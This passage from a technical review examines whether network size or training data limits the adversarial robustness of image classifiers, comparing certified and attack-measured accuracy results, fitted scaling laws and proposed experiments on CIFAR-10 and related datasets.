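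*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten years of such networks. It reports a theorem by Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse that norm-bounded GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm most certificates use. The survey also cites a 2025 result by Murari and coauthors that ReLU networks can also do this if their layers are residual, meaning that each adds a correction to its input. One such layer computes x − 2σ(x), which is −|x|, so the problem with |x| comes from chaining plain ReLU layers, not from the ReLU itself. Both results show that suitable networks exist but give little information about how large they must be.

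### Certified accuracy on images

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods and do not give a best certified accuracy. Their figure of 74% for CIFAR-10 is accuracy measured under attack, not proved. In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev reported that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.04% for an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 8/255, from a network with 49.49% clean accuracy. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues put the best provably robust networks below 63% accuracy, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks. They state neither the norm nor the radius, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between 32% and 63% is progress.

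Whether robustness can be proved depends heavily on the radius. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary residual network, which changes its label within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, with a 1-Lipschitz network that has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.24. This is a clear improvement, but the ℓ2 certificate alone guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of 0.24/√3072 ≈ 0.004, about a seventh of the radius Yang and colleagues used.

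Brau and colleagues cite the finding in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that doubling the training set raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%. None of these figures separates the effect of network size from the effects of training and data.

Certificates can also be wrong in practice. A common method for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and coauthors exploited flaws in one published certifier. The certifier classed a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificate allowed.

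## Do experiments show that size is the limit?

Most experiments on network size measure accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Larger networks usually score higher, but this alone does not show that smaller networks cannot represent a robust rule, because larger networks may also be easier to train or generalize better from the same images. The most useful experiments fix the data and vary the size, or fix the size and vary the data.

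### Early evidence that capacity helps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to raise the network's loss and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. On MNIST, with δ = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, they started with a tiny convolutional network, with layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by 64 units, and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but adversarial training made them predict the same digit for every image. As the networks grew, their loss on attacked training examples fell. A network 16 times as wide as the first reached 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack.

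On CIFAR-10, with δ = 8/255, a residual network with layers ten times the usual width reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness requires much more capacity than clean accuracy, because a boundary that separates balls is more complicated than one that separates points. They proposed this size explanation five years before Li and colleagues proved their theorem.

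The collapse to a single digit is weaker evidence of a size limit than it looks, because training can settle on a constant output even if other weights would make the network robust. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 whatever the adversary does, while a confident but fragile network has a much higher loss under attack.

The distance between the classes does not explain the results either. The separations that Yang and colleagues measured give a ρ of about 0.81 for the MNIST experiment and 0.30 for CIFAR-10, yet accuracy under attack was almost twice as high on MNIST.

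Later work found that the benefit of width depends on how it is measured. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks whose widths differed by a factor of 16. Under a PGD attack of ℓ2 radius 1, the wide network was 10.14 points more accurate. Much of this gap came from a fault in the attack. When a network is so confident that its computed loss is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. After corrections for this and for points where the gradient is undefined, the gap was 0.41 points. Other attacks distorted the comparison less.

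Robustness also depends on where the parameters are, so a parameter count alone predicts it poorly. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a 46-layer network was 0.96 percentage points more accurate under attack than a wider 28-layer network that took about as long to train. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) made networks more robust by narrowing their last stage, although narrowing the earlier stages reduced robustness. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports that the regularization meant to keep predictions stable under attack works less well in wider networks.

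For certified robustness, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) varied network width on MNIST with the training set fixed. Multiplying the width by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave proven upper bounds on the robust error of 6.51%, 5.46%, 4.94%, 4.79% and 5.27%. The bound improved up to a factor of 8 and worsened at 16, as one would expect if something other than size had become the limit.

### Accuracy in 2026

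The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under these attacks with a residual network of 366 million parameters, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Training used 500 million images, nearly all made by image generators, and about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this network first on the RobustBench leaderboard. The highest published accuracy under attack appears to be 74.97%, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Wu, Song and colleagues reached it with a transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 95.76%.

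On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that a network based on Swin-L, a large transformer, has 78.80% accuracy on clean images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at δ = 4/255. Comparing such networks reveals little about the effect of size, because their training differs too. Among four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the other three.

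### Changing one thing at a time

Two of these studies include more controlled comparisons on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Images, training length | Network about three times larger | 71.31% → 72.17% |
| Wu and colleagues | Images, network | Training three times longer | 71.31% → 72.52% |
| Wu and colleagues | Network, training length | From real images only to 90% generated images | 56.85% → 73.77% |
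| Bartoldson and colleagues | Training compute | Network 3.4 times smaller than the 2023 record holder, more images | 70.69% → 71.59% |

The third row uses a weaker attack than the others, so its figures can be compared only with each other. Changing only the data raised the score by 17 points, from 57% to 74%. The data explanation predicts this gain, but the size explanation does not easily account for it, because the network was evidently already large enough to score 74%.

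Tripling the network's size in the first row gained 0.86 points. Each training step took 3.25 times as long, so the larger network added about as much training time as the longer training in the second row, which gained 1.21 points. But the advantage of a larger network may appear only after longer training. The 74.97% result came from training the larger network five times as long as usual, and Wu and colleagues do not report a result for the smaller network trained that long.

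In the last row, a network with 79 million parameters outperformed one with 267 million using the same amount of training compute. Of the results in the table, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that current networks are simply too small.

### A fitted law for size and data

To predict the effect of size and data together, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight residual networks, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. For N parameters and D perfect training images, they fitted the test loss

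L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

Here N is the number of parameters, not of training points. The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked images. Two further constants adjust the data term and the floor of 0.48 for the quality of the generated images. The linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L then converts the loss into accuracy under attack.

Applied to the 366-million-parameter network, with all 500 million images counted as distinct and of the best generator's quality, the formula gives:

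| Assumption | Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Actual size and number of images | 0.695 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited size, same images | 0.636 | 78.1% |
| Unlimited size and number of images, same quality | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited size and number of images, perfect quality | 0.48 | 89.8% |

Unlimited size would add about 4 points, while more and better images would add about 12. For the smallest network, with 6 million parameters, the size term is about 12 points, so size mattered more in the range where earlier researchers worked. Both terms shrink slowly, since halving the size term takes 18 times as many parameters and halving the data term takes 20 times as many images.

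The fit leaves out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because they did worse than the formula predicted. These are the runs in which size was becoming the limit. Including them hardly changes the fitted constants, but their poor fit is a reason not to trust the formula for small networks with plentiful data.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. By their formula, the best use of that budget is to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images. Training it is impractical, but its size is far below the worst-case lower bound of about 10¹⁰³³ parameters for data with the dimension and class separation of CIFAR-10.

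### Images whose label changes

The formula has a ceiling of about 90% however large the network is. If that ceiling is real, size cannot account for the remaining ten points. Another version of the fit, which models data quality in more detail, has a floor of 0.52, which implies a ceiling of about 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues blame attacks that change what an image shows. They gave the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network to three members of their group and to GPT-4. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the unattacked originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%.

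The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because fewer than two of the four people gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Changed labels cannot explain the remaining gap of 17 points.

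The human figure may match the fitted ceiling only by coincidence. The ceiling is for an unlimited network attacked with images designed to fool it, whereas the people saw images designed to fool one particular network.

Invalid images do not make a perfect score impossible, contrary to what Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. An attacked horse that people take for a dog is still within 0.031 of a photograph of a horse, and the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. If the whole distribution is that well separated, the distance classifier still labels the image a horse, which the benchmark counts as correct. It therefore gets a perfect score, even though people disagree with its labels for such images.

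### Networks that fit the training set but not the test set

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert asked whether classifiers with Lipschitz constant 1 lack capacity. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. Both networks fit the training images robustly but did far worse on test images. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified training accuracy even at ℓ2 radius 1, about seven times the usual test radius of 36/255.

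Certified accuracy rose by about 5 points per doubling of the dataset in a comparison of training subsets of different sizes, with the number of epochs adjusted so that every run used the same amount of computation. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the gains leveled off. The convolutional and fully connected networks performed similarly after long training, although convolution normally helps a lot on clean images.

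The architecture itself does not prevent generalization. By changing one parameter of the loss function, Prach and Lampert trained the same network to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy.

A further experiment suggests why robust learning takes more images. It split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and kept only the first 16 and those after the 512th. Ordinary training on these images reached 86% clean test accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% certified accuracy, compared with 62% on complete images. The large components that remain generalize poorly, and an attack can erase the small ones.

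Their theorem, which has the same structure as Nakkiran's second construction, shows how the amount of training data can limit robust accuracy well before network size does. For 50,000 training examples, the inputs have 22 random signs besides the giveaway coordinate. The training set contains at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million sign patterns, so on average over all labelings, no learning method gets above 51% robust accuracy. Yet a network with one ReLU for each positive pattern, or about 50 million parameters, could label every pattern correctly.

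Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not currently the limiting factor. A good fit to the training set, which Li and Li's widest networks also achieved, does not prove this by itself, because memorizing the training set robustly can take far fewer parameters than classifying robustly on the whole distribution.

Adding data while keeping the network size fixed is more informative. Test accuracy should keep rising if data are the limit, but stall if size is, as the growing training set becomes harder to fit. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, accuracy kept rising up to 50,000 images, as it should if data are the limit. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging the 1-Lipschitz networks, the gains eventually diminished. Size may have started to limit accuracy at that point, though the lower quality of the generated images could also explain the smaller gains.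 Prach and Lampert expect larger models to help once there is much more data.

More training data is not a promising solution either. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between neighbouring images that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28. At that dimension, halving the distance to the nearest training image takes about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. A nearest-neighbour rule would need at least 10³¹ images to reduce that distance to about 1 in the ℓ2 norm.

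### Results that seem to favour size

In one study, robustness increased more with model size than with the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the average success rate of attacks, in percent, as 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters). In this fit, a tenfold larger model lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a shorter account of the same study, puts the effect of ten times more data at only about 3 points. But the attacks include random perturbations, geometric masks and changes of style, none of which searches a small ball around an input for the worst case. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and according to the study, data quality can outweigh quantity. The formula cannot hold for all sizes, because it reaches zero at about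 35 billion parameters and gives negative success rates above that.

Size can also help a network learn. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies language models trained to recognize spam, discusses the finding that larger models learn more from each adversarial example, although each round of training takes more compute. If the same is true of images, larger networks may do better on a fixed dataset partly because they use the data more efficiently, which is consistent with the data explanation.

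In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used gradient ascent from random noise to find images that each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They then measured how many directions these images varied along. The figure was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions in a network with 0% accuracy under attack and about 250 in the most robust networks. For natural images of one class, it is about 10. The images thus varied along fewer directions in more robust networks, but the comparison does not show whether size, data or training caused this. These figures describe only the spread of the sampled images. The full set of inputs above the confidence threshold always has dimension 3,072, because a continuous network's confidence stays above the threshold under any small enough change to the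 input.

### What could confirm an exponential lower bound

A lower bound on network size holds for all possible weights, but an experiment tests only the weights that training finds. Failed training runs therefore cannot prove that a network is too small, although finding a robust network shows that its size is sufficient.

A need for exponentially many parameters could also look like a limit that size cannot overcome. By Yarotsky's worst-case rate at fixed depth, the error shrinks like N^(−1/d). With d = 3,072, going from 6 to 316 million parameters would reduce it by only 0.13%. In a fitted curve, a term that changes this little would be absorbed into the constant, so the floor of 0.48 could include error that only an astronomically large network would remove. The floor could equally be due to invalid images. Experiments at feasible sizes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

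Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone also cannot show whether the required network size grows exponentially with the dimension, because all its images have the same dimension. Enlarging the images would not help, because that adds pixels but no new directions in which the data vary.

Artificial data would allow a better test. One could fix ε and δ, generate unlimited fresh examples, and find the smallest network with, say, 10% robust error at each intrinsic dimension k. If this size grows exponentially, each added dimension multiplies it by roughly the same factor. For freely labelled grids with five values per coordinate, the counting bound grows by a factor of about √5 per dimension, or about 3,000 from k = 10 to k = 20. If the size grew like k², it would only quadruple over the same range. Clean error would have to stay low throughout, or the experiment would measure how hard the task is rather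 than how hard it is to classify robustly.

Such a test needs a control, because training might fail even when the network is large enough. Checkerboard labels would work, because a small robust network for them is known to exist. If the smallest network that training can make robust grew just as fast on the checkerboard, the growth would reflect the training method. This could happen, because gradient descent is known to have trouble learning whether a sum is odd or even.

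If a network of ordinary size had a certified robust error near zero on a large set of new photographs, that would show that this distribution does not need an enormous network. The evidence that it does need one could only be circumstantial: small networks would keep failing, even on their own training images, as fresh images were added and training improved, and only larger networks would do better.
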